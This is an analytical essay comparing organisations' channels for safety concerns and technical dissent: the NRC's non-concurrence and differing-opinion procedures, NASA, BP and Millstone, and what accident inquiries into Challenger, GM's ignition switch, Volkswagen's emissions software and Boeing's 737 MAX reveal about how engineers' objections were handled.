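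At the Millstone meeting, Michael Morris, the chief executive of the plant's owner, told the regulator that employees he had recently had breakfast with "felt very comfortable" raising any issue with him. He found this encouraging, but employees who were uncomfortable with him would have been unlikely to tell him so. Later in the meeting, his colleagues showed that requests for confidentiality had been rising as the company cut its number of managers from about 126 to 58. The regulator's chairman asked how this fitted with the claim that staff felt safe. A vice-president replied that people who had not been selected for a post wanted privacy, and another executive said that a fall in anonymous reporting showed trust in the system. Both explanations are plausible, but fear could also have contributed to the rise in requests.

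A manager can't learn what staff think of him by counting visitors, because a trusted manager and a feared one may both have few. Millstone had a better method. Every few months, staff rated their own leaders on a scale from 1 to 8, and anyone who scored below 4 had to improve. The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.80 a year later.

Some workers also fear using channels that promise anonymity. Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at Prudhoe Bay, said that workers were afraid to use OpenTalk but considered Sporkin's office one of their best options, according to AP's *BP Considers Ending Whistleblower Program*. At Boeing, an expert panel found that workers doubted the company would protect their anonymity. Some people also stop reporting because they never hear what happened. United Technologies addressed that problem cheaply by replying in writing, and a company could easily require managers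 to do the same when employees bring them concerns through an open door.

### Who uses the channels, and for what

| Channel | Who could use it | Volume | What the concerns were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Technologies ombudsman | 203,000 employees, suppliers, customers | Nearly 60,000 in 18 years | About 4% possible ethical violations or crimes |
| BP ombudsman | BP's US employees and contractors | 252 in about four years | In Alaska, about 26% process safety or condition of equipment |
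| BP OpenTalk | Employees, contractors and others | 742 in 2010 | Mix not published |
| Millstone concerns programme | Current and former employees and contractors | About 14 a month in 1997 | Safety, management, security, harassment; shares not published |
| Millstone condition reports | Anyone at the plant | Over 10,000 a year | Faults and problems with procedures |

Sporkin gives the best breakdown by subject, covering 112 concerns from Alaska. Fifty (45%) were about retaliation and harassment, personnel issues or leadership, with retaliation and harassment the largest category at 35. Another 30 (27%) were about workers' personal safety, and three were environmental. Only 29 (26%) were about process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, or the condition of equipment, which are the categories most likely to involve an engineering decision. BP created the office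 because of corroded pipes, yet personnel matters outnumbered these technical concerns by nearly two to one. The technical share is probably lower at most companies, since United Technologies' 4% figure for misconduct means that many of the questions there could have been about matters such as pay, travel and parking.

Use of these channels varies widely between sites. Of the BP office's 252 concerns, 148 came from Alaska, probably in part because Flaherty had been taking confidential concerns there since 2002 and workers knew whom to call. Garde told AP that the office had received no complaints about Deepwater Horizon before the rig exploded in April 2010, and that she wished someone had called. United Technologies increased the share of its cases from outside North America from 10% in 1995 to 29% in 2003 by appointing local administrators and offering translation, which suggests that a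 company can extend a channel's reach by spending money on it.

Overall use is low. According to BP, OpenTalk cases fell from 1,065 in 2006 to 742 in 2010. Staff numbers also fell, so the rate dropped less steeply, from 1.1 to 0.9 cases per 100 employees a year. United Technologies' programme averaged about 1.6 per 100. None of the companies published figures by rank or profession, so it is not known how many users were engineers. Individual cases came from an inspection technician, an engineer and a senior pipeline employee, so people at more than one level used the channels.

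The channels work worst for contractors. Sporkin called contractor retaliation the biggest category of concerns his office received, and some contracting firms resisted giving the office information. BP could tell its own managers not to retaliate, but Sneed worked for Acuren, and Abbott's agency could end his contract on five days' notice. Millstone responded by having its review board examine contractors' dismissals as well as employees', except when a contractor left because a planned job had finished. Its departure checklist also offered contractors a meeting with the concerns programme. A contractor has less to lose by raising a concern at that point, but the job it relates to may already be complete.

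## Formal procedures for technical disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which made Millstone's owner repair its concerns programme, also has two technical dissent procedures for its own staff. They do not design reactors, but they decide which safety limits apply and whether a damaged plant may keep running. The NRC has published audits, surveys and case files on these procedures, whereas most organisations keep such records private or never compile them.

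### Drafts and settled positions

Before the NRC issues a technical document, the staff and managers who worked on it sign to show that they agree, or "concur". Since 2006, an employee who helped write or review a draft has been able to object formally through the *non-concurrence process*. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes the steps. The employee writes the objection on a form, and their supervisor adds comments. The manager responsible for the document replies and records any changes. The official due to sign the document then reads the whole file and either signs or sends the draft back.

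In most cases, the official who signed the document also judged the objection to it. Later NRC rules (2020) gave the final decision to a senior executive above the signer. Contractors cannot use the objection process.

Employees and contractors who dispute a position that the NRC has already adopted can file a *differing professional opinion*. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous can file through a colleague. A panel, normally of at least three people, reviews the case, and one member should come from a list that the filer proposes. A senior manager reads the panel's report and makes the decision. The filer can then appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top career official, although POGO found in 2020 that contractors could not. The current directive (NRC, 2023) sets a target of 135 working days for the decision and 77 more for an appeal, about ten months in all.

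By POGO's figures, NRC staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing opinions a year from 2010 to 2018. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum 2015) reports that 2,981 employees answered a staff survey in 2012, so the two procedures together drew at most about six filings a year per 1,000 staff, compared with about nine for BP's OpenTalk hotline.

Employees who file non-concurrences tend to be senior. The inspector general's auditors interviewed 17 of them, and 11 were at or above the highest grade of the ordinary pay scale. This may be partly because senior staff write and review more of the documents. Because most of these filers were senior, their experience is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would fare.

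### Three paragraphs in a reactor assessment

The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* records a small dispute from objection to outcome. In 2013 three project managers objected to an assessment they had helped write about the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a gas-cooled reactor that the Department of Energy was planning. The department had cited a safety goal that the Commission set in 1990, while it was considering water-cooled reactors. The goal was for core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The project managers feared that future NRC staff would apply such guidance to a type of reactor it did not fit, and they proposed three paragraphs to prevent this.

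Their division director had already refused by email, saying that the assessment made the agency's view clear enough. In comments on the form, the supervisor agreed and added that the document was ready and not worth delaying. Managers then decided on other major revisions, partly because of work that followed the Fukushima accident. These revisions delayed the document anyway, so the managers concluded that their main reason for refusing no longer applied. They added two of the paragraphs as proposed and the third with changes.

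The objection almost certainly changed the document, because the other revisions did not touch that section. But it succeeded only once there was no longer any downside to accepting it. Nobody had argued that the paragraphs were wrong, and the same objection would have failed if the document had gone out on time.

The form also has boxes for the outcome, but they record whether the filers were satisfied, so a tally of them would not show how many documents changed. In this case the agency added nearly all the text the three filers asked for, yet one concurred and the other two continued to object.

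### The Palo Verde generator

A more serious dispute began when one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona. The generators power safety equipment if the plant loses outside electricity. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, but the repair would take far longer. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC approved both requests.

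Troy Pruett filed differing opinions against the two approvals. He was in charge of reactor projects in the NRC region that includes Palo Verde and supervised the inspectors at the plant. He argued that the approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices.

Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes what followed. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency. The panel had four members, one from Pruett's list and three whom management chose. It reported in June 2017 that it was "not unanimous" in concluding that the staff should have approved the requests. It also made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett:

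- The agency's guidance put the limit for such requests at 14 days, and the staff had not explained why they set it aside.
- The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would fail or be out of service during the repair.
- The staff had not independently checked the owner's risk figures before the first approval.
- In 2015 another plant, DC Cook, had asked for 65 days in much the same circumstances, and the agency had refused.

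The approvals stood. Lochbaum could not understand how the panel had found so many reasons why Pruett was right and still ruled against him. One possible explanation is that the staff could have reached a safe decision through a faulty process, and most of the panel's observations are about guidance and documentation. But the assumption that nothing else would fail bears on safety itself, as does the panel's finding that the first approval did not properly document how staff had judged whether the surviving generator might fail for the same reason.

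Lochbaum also objects that management will always choose a majority of the panel. Filers had made the same complaint seventeen years earlier to auditors for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000). One former employee told them that a panel member in effect had to check his own calculations. Panel members chosen by managers may still be fair, but a filer who loses has little reason to believe they were.

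Pruett's opinions could hardly have affected the reactor. It had permission to run for 62 days, about nine weeks, while the current target for deciding a differing opinion is 27 weeks. Senior officials are supposed to act sooner on a filing that appears to have immediate safety significance, but otherwise the procedure is too slow for a dispute about a temporary risk. At most, Pruett could expect a different answer to the next such request. The panel recommended new guidance on long repairs and a review of each unusual approval before staff treat it as a precedent.

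### How many decisions changed

According to a post on the NRC's blog, staff filed 28 differing opinions between 2004 and 2014. One filer withdrew, and the agency issued 24 decisions. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 24 changed the disputed position.

The NRC probably did not know which filings had made a difference. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, recommended that the agency start tracking which ones "made a positive difference". Earlier auditors could not establish how many filings there had been. In 2000 they concluded that the agency had no accurate list of differing opinions, and in 2010 they found 20 non-concurrence forms from the previous three years but thought there might be others.

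The nearest substitute is the filers' opinions. For the same 2014 post, the agency surveyed the 12 filers of differing opinions who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. This is a good result, but a filer could say the process added value even if it only improved the reasons for an unchanged decision. The survey also left out filers who had quit. In the 2000 audit, the former employee who criticised the panel said he would still work at the agency if he had not filed.

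That audit was much less favourable. Of 27 staff with experience of the procedure, only nine thought it had directly addressed their issue, and 11 of the 21 who had an opinion called it ineffective. The agency revised its rules in 2004, which may explain some of the improvement.

Non-concurrence seems to satisfy a smaller share of its users than the differing opinion process. In a 2013 survey of employees who had used non-concurrence, 32% said that the agency fully considered their views before deciding, compared with seven of the nine who had filed differing opinions. The design of the procedures may explain the gap. A panel from outside the dispute reviews a differing opinion, whereas the manager responsible for the draft wrote the reply to a non-concurrence, and the person about to sign the draft usually made the final decision. The two groups may also differ in other ways, and nine people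 are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In the cases made public, filers have more often changed the agency's rules than the decision they objected to. In 2019 an employee who disagreed with the agency about reactor fuel lost at the first stage and appealed. The Executive Director for Operations replied that the agency had made or would make "several important changes" to its processes as a result. POGO describes such outcomes as "not uncommon". A clearer rule can matter more than one licence decision because it applies to every later case.

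Managers then have to carry out the change, and they don't always do so. The auditors in 2000 described a panel that rejected an employee's technical argument but found flaws in the programme concerned and recommended improvements. The office director agreed, but the division director who was supposed to act on the recommendations ignored them. Harrison's remedy was to list every follow-up action and its status on an internal web page, so that any employee could see which ones were overdue.

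### What happens to people who file

The 2013 survey also asked employees who had filed non-concurrences how the agency had treated them. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% of those who took part reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought managers had passed them over for promotion and 25% reported verbal abuse.

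The number of people who answered is not public. The NRC blacked it out when it released a study of reprisals in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), saying that the number could help to identify them. The study describes the group as small. The four percentages on retaliation exactly match six, five, two and two people out of eight, but 32%, the share who felt fully considered, is impossible with fewer than 19 people. A single group would need at least 56 members to produce all five percentages, and a group that size would not be small for a procedure that draws about 15 filings a year.

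A likelier explanation is that the survey asked about particular harms only if someone had already reported a negative consequence. If so, the 75% is a share of the people who felt harmed, not of everyone who filed, and could represent as few as six people. That would still be serious for a procedure with so few users.

In the inspector general's 2010 audit, auditors tested the claim about reviews by comparing filers' appraisals from before and after they filed. Three filers received a lower rating in the next period. Nothing in the appraisals linked the lower ratings to the filing, and the auditors did not report how many ratings rose or how often ratings fell among other staff. Some ratings would fall by chance, so these three cases neither confirm nor rule out retaliation.

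The 2016 results of a survey of differing-opinion filers don't show how often retaliation happens, because very few people seem to have responded. POGO quotes the finding that everyone who answered that year reported negative consequences. Lochbaum (2018) obtained the uncensored page and reports in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that every answer from 2016 was 0% or 100%, which is what a single respondent would produce. He adds that more than one filer told him privately that they had reported consequences in the survey, so there were probably at least two respondents.

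Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing opinions, wrote that managers left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. Pruett reported that senior executives had called differing opinions "nuclear bombs" and had said that managers who filed them made staff distrust management. Asked about the 2013 survey, an agency spokesman pointed to a division chief who had filed a non-concurrence that year and still had his job, but that example does not show whether lower-ranking staff could safely do the same.

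Formal complaints are rare. The study of reprisals found only about five reports in three years, and suggested that employees might not complain because they expected nobody to believe them or feared further retaliation. It could not measure how many kept quiet.

### Fifteen per cent willing, or unwilling

Fear matters most if it stops people from filing, and two sources give opposite figures on employees' willingness to file. The NRC's blog reported that only 15% of the agency's employees would be unwilling to file a differing opinion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) states that only 15% would be willing.

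The agency's version is correct, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2017 page evidently reversed the figure. In 2015 Lochbaum, writing for the same organisation, reported 69% willing and 15% unwilling in the same series of surveys. The next survey, later that year, found about 62% willing and 15% unwilling, with the rest unsure.

These procedures have a wide reach compared with the other devices. In 2012, 91% of staff knew of them. However, 82% of those unwilling to use them in 2015 gave negative consequences as their reason, or about one in eight of all employees. About a third of staff thought that filing would harm a career, and about half did not know whether it would. People who say in a survey that they would file may also reconsider when they would have to contradict a particular manager.

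The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. Nearly all of that gain came before 2009.

### The 2018 review

John Harrison, a process specialist at the NRC, led the 2018 review. He and his colleagues collected more than 400 complaints and over 200 suggestions from staff, managers and outsiders. He defined a "viable" differing view as one that would, under the right conditions, substantially change a decision or the basis for it. The procedures can fail because an employee with a viable view never raises it, or because the employee raises it and nothing changes.

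Harrison's interviews suggested that staff were less likely to file a formal disagreement if they expected a bad experience, and that a main reason for expecting one was the belief that filing achieved nothing. One badly handled case can therefore deter colleagues who only heard about it. Harrison's interviewees agreed that the number of filings does not measure success.

People who had filed cases mostly complained that the procedures were ineffective, for example because reviewers were not independent, while the people who decided cases mostly complained that they were inefficient, since a panel takes experts away from other work for months. Harrison called this conflict the biggest challenge of the project, because the procedures had to work better and also take fewer hours.

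His answer was to match the effort to the importance of the issue. A decision-maker could settle a repeated complaint without a panel if it contained nothing new and an earlier review had been thorough, and the filer could still appeal. This is reasonable for repeated complaints, but it lets an official who may find panels a burden decide whether to convene one, so the filer's protection depends on that official recognising new evidence.

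Harrison also recommended an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, to coach both sides, look for informal solutions and talk to everyone after each case. He expected such skills to do more good than any other change. Three of the four organisations he used for comparison had an ombudsman: NASA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug company Pfizer. The ombudsman does not need authority in this arrangement, because a panel and a senior manager deal with the technical question.

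The senior managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to state their views and get a reply. This position is defensible, since an engineer who receives written reasons is better off than one who is ignored, and the reasons may help whoever faces the same question later. But if the NRC would keep the procedures regardless, their survival since 1980 is not evidence that they improve decisions. In the 2010 audit, some employees defined success as managers considering their objection, and some signers thought it was enough that someone had raised one, so neither group's standard required anything to change.

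POGO reported in 2020 that the agency planned to adopt all 20 of Harrison's recommendations and had completed 12. The 2023 directive for differing opinions puts several into effect by creating a "rapid resolution" process and a "Tiger Team" (the review's name for a group of respected experts who quickly assess a new case), and by letting deputies decide cases. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a goal of 120. If those were calendar days, the new target of 135 working days, or about 190 calendar days, mostly moves the goal closer to the agency's existing pace.

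The directive also refers to a new policy on allegations of retaliation. The study of reprisals had found that the NRC had no specific process for investigating them, and Congress later required the agency to report on its follow-up to the study. No published survey yet shows whether these changes have made staff more willing to file, or more likely to succeed when they do.

### NASA and the other agencies

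POGO's 2020 review of six agencies distinguished channels that *report* dissent, which make sure that leaders hear an objection, from channels that *resolve* it, which require the agency to reach a conclusion.

| Channel | Type | What follows a submission |
|---|---|---|
| State Department, Dissent Channel | Reports | A reply, usually within 60 days |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID), Direct Channel | Reports | A reply within 30 days |
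| NRC, differing professional opinion | Resolves | Panel review, a senior manager's decision, possible appeal |
| Department of Energy, differing professional opinion | Resolves | Panel review, a senior manager's decision, possible appeal |
| NASA, dissenting opinion | Resolves | Each level of management rules in turn, up to the Administrator |
| FDA, drug evaluation centre | Resolves | Successive managers rule, then an advisory panel reviews |

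Staff have used the State Department's dissent channel only five to ten times in a typical year since 1971, and the replies can have little substance. Several former employees told POGO that a reply might simply restate existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, heard long afterwards that his memorandum had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

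Reporting alone sometimes works. A USAID officer, José Garzón, used the agency's channel to complain that it employed too few Hispanic staff. The agency then reviewed its practice of rejecting applicants without a master's degree, found that this excluded a disproportionate share of minority candidates, and changed its standards, which was much easier than changing a war strategy.

POGO judged that resolving a dispute takes longer but is "much more likely to result in identifiable changes". This is plausible, but POGO had no counts to support it. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the agencies that resolve disputes mostly handle technical ones, in which new calculations can change someone's mind. The State Department's disputes are often about what the country should want, which an expert panel could not settle.

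NASA and the NRC make different trade-offs. At NASA, an engineer can object before a decision is final, and managers usually hold the decision while the dispute lasts, though they can go ahead if they accept responsibility for the risk. That suits a launch or a test far better than the NRC's differing opinion, which comes after the decision. But NASA dissents are decided by managers further up the same organisation, with no independent panel. The FDA's drug centre combines the two approaches by sending a dispute up through its managers and then to a panel, and urgent cases can go straight to the panel.

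At least two NASA dissents have reached the Administrator. Two cases that one safety official helped run took between four and seven months. Nobody can say how often NASA's process is used or how often dissenters win, because the agency settles disputes at the lowest possible level and keeps no central record of them. Handling disputes this way probably makes dissent quicker and less dramatic, but it also prevents the agency from learning whether the process works.

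NASA also has an anonymous channel for reporting safety hazards, set up after the Challenger accident. Staff and contractors mail reports to an outside firm, which removes identifying details before safety officials see them. By July 2020 the channel had received at least 808 reports in 33 years, about 25 a year. Officials close a case only when all the corrective action is complete, which usually takes nine to 18 months if the hazard is not critical. In 2000 the NRC's auditors found that a division director could ignore a recommendation after the case had ended, and NASA's rule deals with that problem.

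Contractors' staff can make up most of the workforce that a procedure needs to reach. In 2020, the Department of Energy had about 14,000 employees of its own, while over 95,000 people worked for its contractors. Contractors' staff can appeal to headquarters over a technical dissent, which matters because a senior manager at the contractor can make the first decision. POGO also notes that the department's contractors have a long history of retaliating against staff who speak up, so a right of appeal may not be enough to get people to use the procedure.

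The US Environmental Protection Agency has since adopted a procedure that combines reporting and resolving. Under EPA (2025) guidance, a scientist who disagrees sets out a "differing scientific opinion" in a summary of up to about 500 words. Colleagues, managers or outside reviewers may settle the disagreement. If they do not, the opinion goes into the papers decision-makers read before deciding. The NRC likewise attaches non-concurrence forms to documents it sends to its commissioners. Neither agency requires its leaders to agree with the dissenter, but both show them the objection while they can still act on it.

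## Accident and scandal inquiries

Most organisations don't disclose what happened to an engineer's objection. After an accident or scandal, investigators can read the emails, question the people involved and trace a technical decision back to those who doubted it. They have done this for the Challenger launch, General Motors' ignition switch, Volkswagen's emissions software and Boeing's 737 MAX. For each case, the relevant questions are which ethics measures were in place, whether engineers objected, how they raised their objections and what happened to the decision.

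### Challenger

Thiokol's engineers had objected long before the launch. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the booster seals, warned Robert Lund in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. Thiokol set up a team to fix the problem, but by October its members were complaining that they couldn't get the support they needed, and the shuttle kept flying with the old joint.

The night before Challenger's launch, the engineers' objection reached the NASA managers in charge of the boosters, but the presidential commission found that it went no higher. The officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to that night's teleconference between Thiokol and NASA.

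On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA's system for reporting hazards by mail did not exist yet, and it would have been too slow. Today's Formal Dissent process might have helped, but the dissenters worked for a contractor whose own managers had withdrawn the objection. Someone at NASA would have had to raise the objection for them, or they would have had to go around their employer.

### General Motors' ignition switch

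General Motors took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars with a faulty ignition switch, which the company linked to at least 13 deaths, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate.

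Engineers reported the switch fault in the company's problem-tracking system in November 2004, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). In February 2005 the company told dealers about the fault and its cause, and suggested that drivers take unnecessary items off their key chains. On 1 March engineers gave a review committee two possible "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

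Routine fault reporting of this kind handled most problems at the Millstone nuclear plant, and at GM it got the fault to people with authority within months. They left the switch unfixed because they saw a stalling engine as an inconvenience to customers and did not realise that the airbags would not inflate. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said that Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. If so, nobody had raised a safety objection at that stage for managers to overrule, and an ombudsman can't help an engineer who doesn't know that a fault is dangerous.

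The inquiry could have missed an earlier objection. In testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas described his task as finding out why the recall took so long. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use this switch instead of a safer one. General Motors quietly adopted the safer design in 2006, for new cars only. The company started its Speak Up for Safety programme in 2014, after the recalls had begun.

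### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The company hired a law firm to investigate but never published a full report. The best official account is the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017.

According to that statement, engineers objected to the software in the autumn of 2006. Their supervisors supported them and took the matter to a more senior supervisor, who decided to go ahead and warned those present not to get caught. The software stayed in the cars for another nine years.

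Volkswagen had begun using outside lawyers as ombudsmen that same year, mainly to receive reports of corruption, but the engineers are not known to have gone to them. Because this was misconduct, it should have been an easier case for a channel for raising concerns than Challenger or the ignition switch. Everyone in the room knew what the software was for, so no expert panel was needed. An open-door policy would not have helped, because the engineers had already reached a senior manager, who approved the software.

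### The 737 MAX: questions with wrong answers

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

House Transportation Committee staff read Boeing's internal emails and found that engineers had raised nearly every relevant question. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, moved the tail without a command, and he judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should give the failure its most serious hazard rating. In December 2015, another engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test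 pilot found that MCAS was working against his controls, a colleague asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. The colleague was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately.

The test pilot's complaint went into Boeing's fault-tracking system. On 22 June 2016, participants in a review meeting considered it together with the question about a faulty sensor. They concluded that other systems would also react to the failure, that the effect of MCAS would be small by comparison, and that there was "no need to redesign". Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

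A hotline would probably not have helped, because the meeting's notes record no real violation of a requirement. The engineers asked the right colleagues, got an answer and, as far as the emails show, accepted it. A technical dissent procedure would have helped only if one of them had remained unconvinced. An independent review, like the one Davis found at Amoco Chemical, would not have depended on an engineer continuing to object.

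The emails also show why a concern can pass through many people without reaching the person in charge. Teal said the engineers reported to the heads of their own disciplines rather than directly to him. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four employees authorised to act for the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had seen these documents or helped to prepare them, but the House staff found no sign that anyone told the agency.

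### Curtis Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank was a Boeing engineer who worked on how crews interact with the flight deck. He and others proposed "synthetic airspeed", a system that estimates speed from other data and can expose a faulty sensor. Boeing's 787 already had it. Ewbank said that engineers raised the idea with managers three times, and that the managers rejected it because of the cost and because pilots might need more training. A 2013 internal email supports his account of the training concern. In it, a pilot on Boeing's technical staff warned that the system would probably jeopardise the programme's goal of keeping training to a minimum.

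Ewbank left in protest in 2015 and later came back. After the first crash he began writing down what he remembered of the design process. He submitted this account as an internal ethics complaint on 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). He wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances". He also recalled a manager arguing against his changes in 2015, saying "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

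The complaint is the best-known use of a formal channel in the MAX case, but we can't tell from it whether the channel could have prevented the crashes. During the design work, Ewbank had gone through the ordinary route, proposing changes to managers with authority over the product, and they turned him down. It is also unclear how much synthetic airspeed would have helped. The House staff thought it might have given the first crew another clue to the faulty sensor, but the second crew diagnosed the fault correctly and still crashed.

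Ewbank later recommended that an independent panel of experts, rather than company lawyers trying to limit liability, assess ethical concerns about designs. The nuclear regulator's procedure for differing opinions is similar, and such a panel would suit a dispute over whether synthetic airspeed was worth its cost.

Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, used formal complaints much earlier. From 2008 he reported that suppliers of wings and fuselage sections for the 787 were not following required procedures. He said one ethics case ended with a finding that the suppliers didn't have to follow the procedures until Boeing had its production certificate. In 2021 the committee's staff wrote that some of the same suppliers were still producing defective parts, and that Boeing had halted deliveries of the 787. Bickeboeller's account is one side of the dispute, but the later defects make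 it hard to dismiss.

### Speak Up and the expert panel

Boeing launched Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports about product safety, quality and ethics, in 2019. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the more than 1,000 employees who approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, came off a 737-9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing when the plane left the factory. Workers had opened the plug for a repair without recording it.

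No one is known to have objected to that job, and without a record, nothing prompted the inspectors to check the bolts. A senior member of the door team later testified that his colleagues were under heavy pressure and had never been trained specifically on door plugs, according to Lean Blog's *Why Speak-Up Programs Fail*.

By then a panel of experts was already finishing a review of Boeing that Congress had ordered after the two crashes. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. In the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, it described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Several findings concern Speak Up directly:

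- Employees didn't understand which reporting system to use or when.
- They doubted that Speak Up would protect their anonymity.
- A manager who set pay and promotions might also investigate a report from his own staff.
- People who reported a problem did not always hear what came of it.

Boeing employees preferred telling their manager about concerns to using any of the reporting systems. This open-door channel had the weakest records, and the panel could not establish whether managers recorded and resolved the concerns systematically.

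The panel also found that Boeing paid plenty of attention to speaking, but little or none to seeking or listening, in its slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen." Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022. Boeing had given the employees who act for the FAA more protection by moving them away from the managers of the projects they checked. Some still reported that their leaders had treated them differently, or had changed their assignments, after they raised concerns.

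These findings came mostly from interviews, and the panel did not count how many employees held each view. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel had no mandate to trace individual accidents, so it can't show that a better Speak Up program would have prevented one. But it interviewed line workers, engineers and executives at six sites, so its account of the reporting channels does not depend on a few well-known dissenters.

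### What Boeing has changed since

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the direct manager of the person who filed them, and that person can now follow progress on a private page. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) presents these changes as a response to employee requests.

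The rule about managers was overdue. Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Boeing's 737 factory, alleged in 2024 that Speak Up had sent his report about mishandled defective parts to the managers he was complaining about. Boeing said it was reviewing his claims. The new rule would not cover every such case, because a report could still go to the manager's colleague or boss.

The number of reports at Boeing more than tripled from 2023 to 2024, rising by 220%. Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* noted that Boeing did not publish how many reports there were, and suggested that the door-plug accident explained part of the rise. The engineers' union asked what the reports were about. Boeing later wrote that reporting had nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If both figures describe the same reports, the number grew by up to a quarter in 2025, so the surge was not just a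 brief reaction to the accident. But a lasting rise doesn't show whether any of the reports changed how Boeing designs or builds planes.

Boeing's surveys of the employees who act for the FAA are more useful, because they ask about experiences. An outside company ran them.

| Year | Share who perceived interference in the past 12 months |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 13.9% |
| 2023 | 12.1% |
| 2024 | 8.9% |

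About 600 people answered in 2024, so 8.9% is roughly 54 people. If a similar number answered in 2022, the fall over two years is larger than chance would normally produce, but the fall from 2023 to 2024 is not. Boeing reported a further survey in 2025 and a significant improvement since 2022, but did not give the new percentage. A third of those invited in 2024 did not reply, and people who distrust the company may have been less likely to do so. In the FAA's own 2021 survey of staff in the same role, 35% of respondents voiced concern about undue influence. That question was broader, so the two results are not directly comparable.

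Other changes do not rely on anyone speaking up. An unannounced inspection, for example, could find a missing bolt that nobody had reported. Auditors made 475 unannounced product inspections at five commercial aircraft sites in 2025, according to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). The company also carried out 59 reviews of whether factory work matched the engineering requirements.

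Conflicts over schedules continue. Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk, Boeing's air-taxi subsidiary, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired her in March 2025 after she filed two internal safety reports. The reports accused executives of pushing engineers to cut testing of critical flight software before a first flight. Boeing declined to comment and Wisk did not respond, according to The Seattle Times' *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims*. The aircraft flew in December 2025. In November 2026, as output rose, Boeing's safety chief said the company needed to stay close to factory workers to keep hearing difficult safety information, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026).

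### Three ways to fail

| Decision | Devices at the time | Objection and route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch | No channel that could act overnight | Memo in 1985, then a teleconference | Managers reversed the engineers' advice |
| GM ignition switch | Problem tracking, review committees | Engineers reported a fault, not a danger | Cars on the road kept the switch until 2014 |
| Volkswagen software | Outside lawyers as ombudsmen | Objection through supervisors | Software stayed |
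| MCAS and its single sensor | Fault tracking, ethics complaints | Questions by email and at a review | No redesign until after the crashes |
| Synthetic airspeed | Ethics complaints | Proposals to managers; ethics complaint after the crashes | Rejected |
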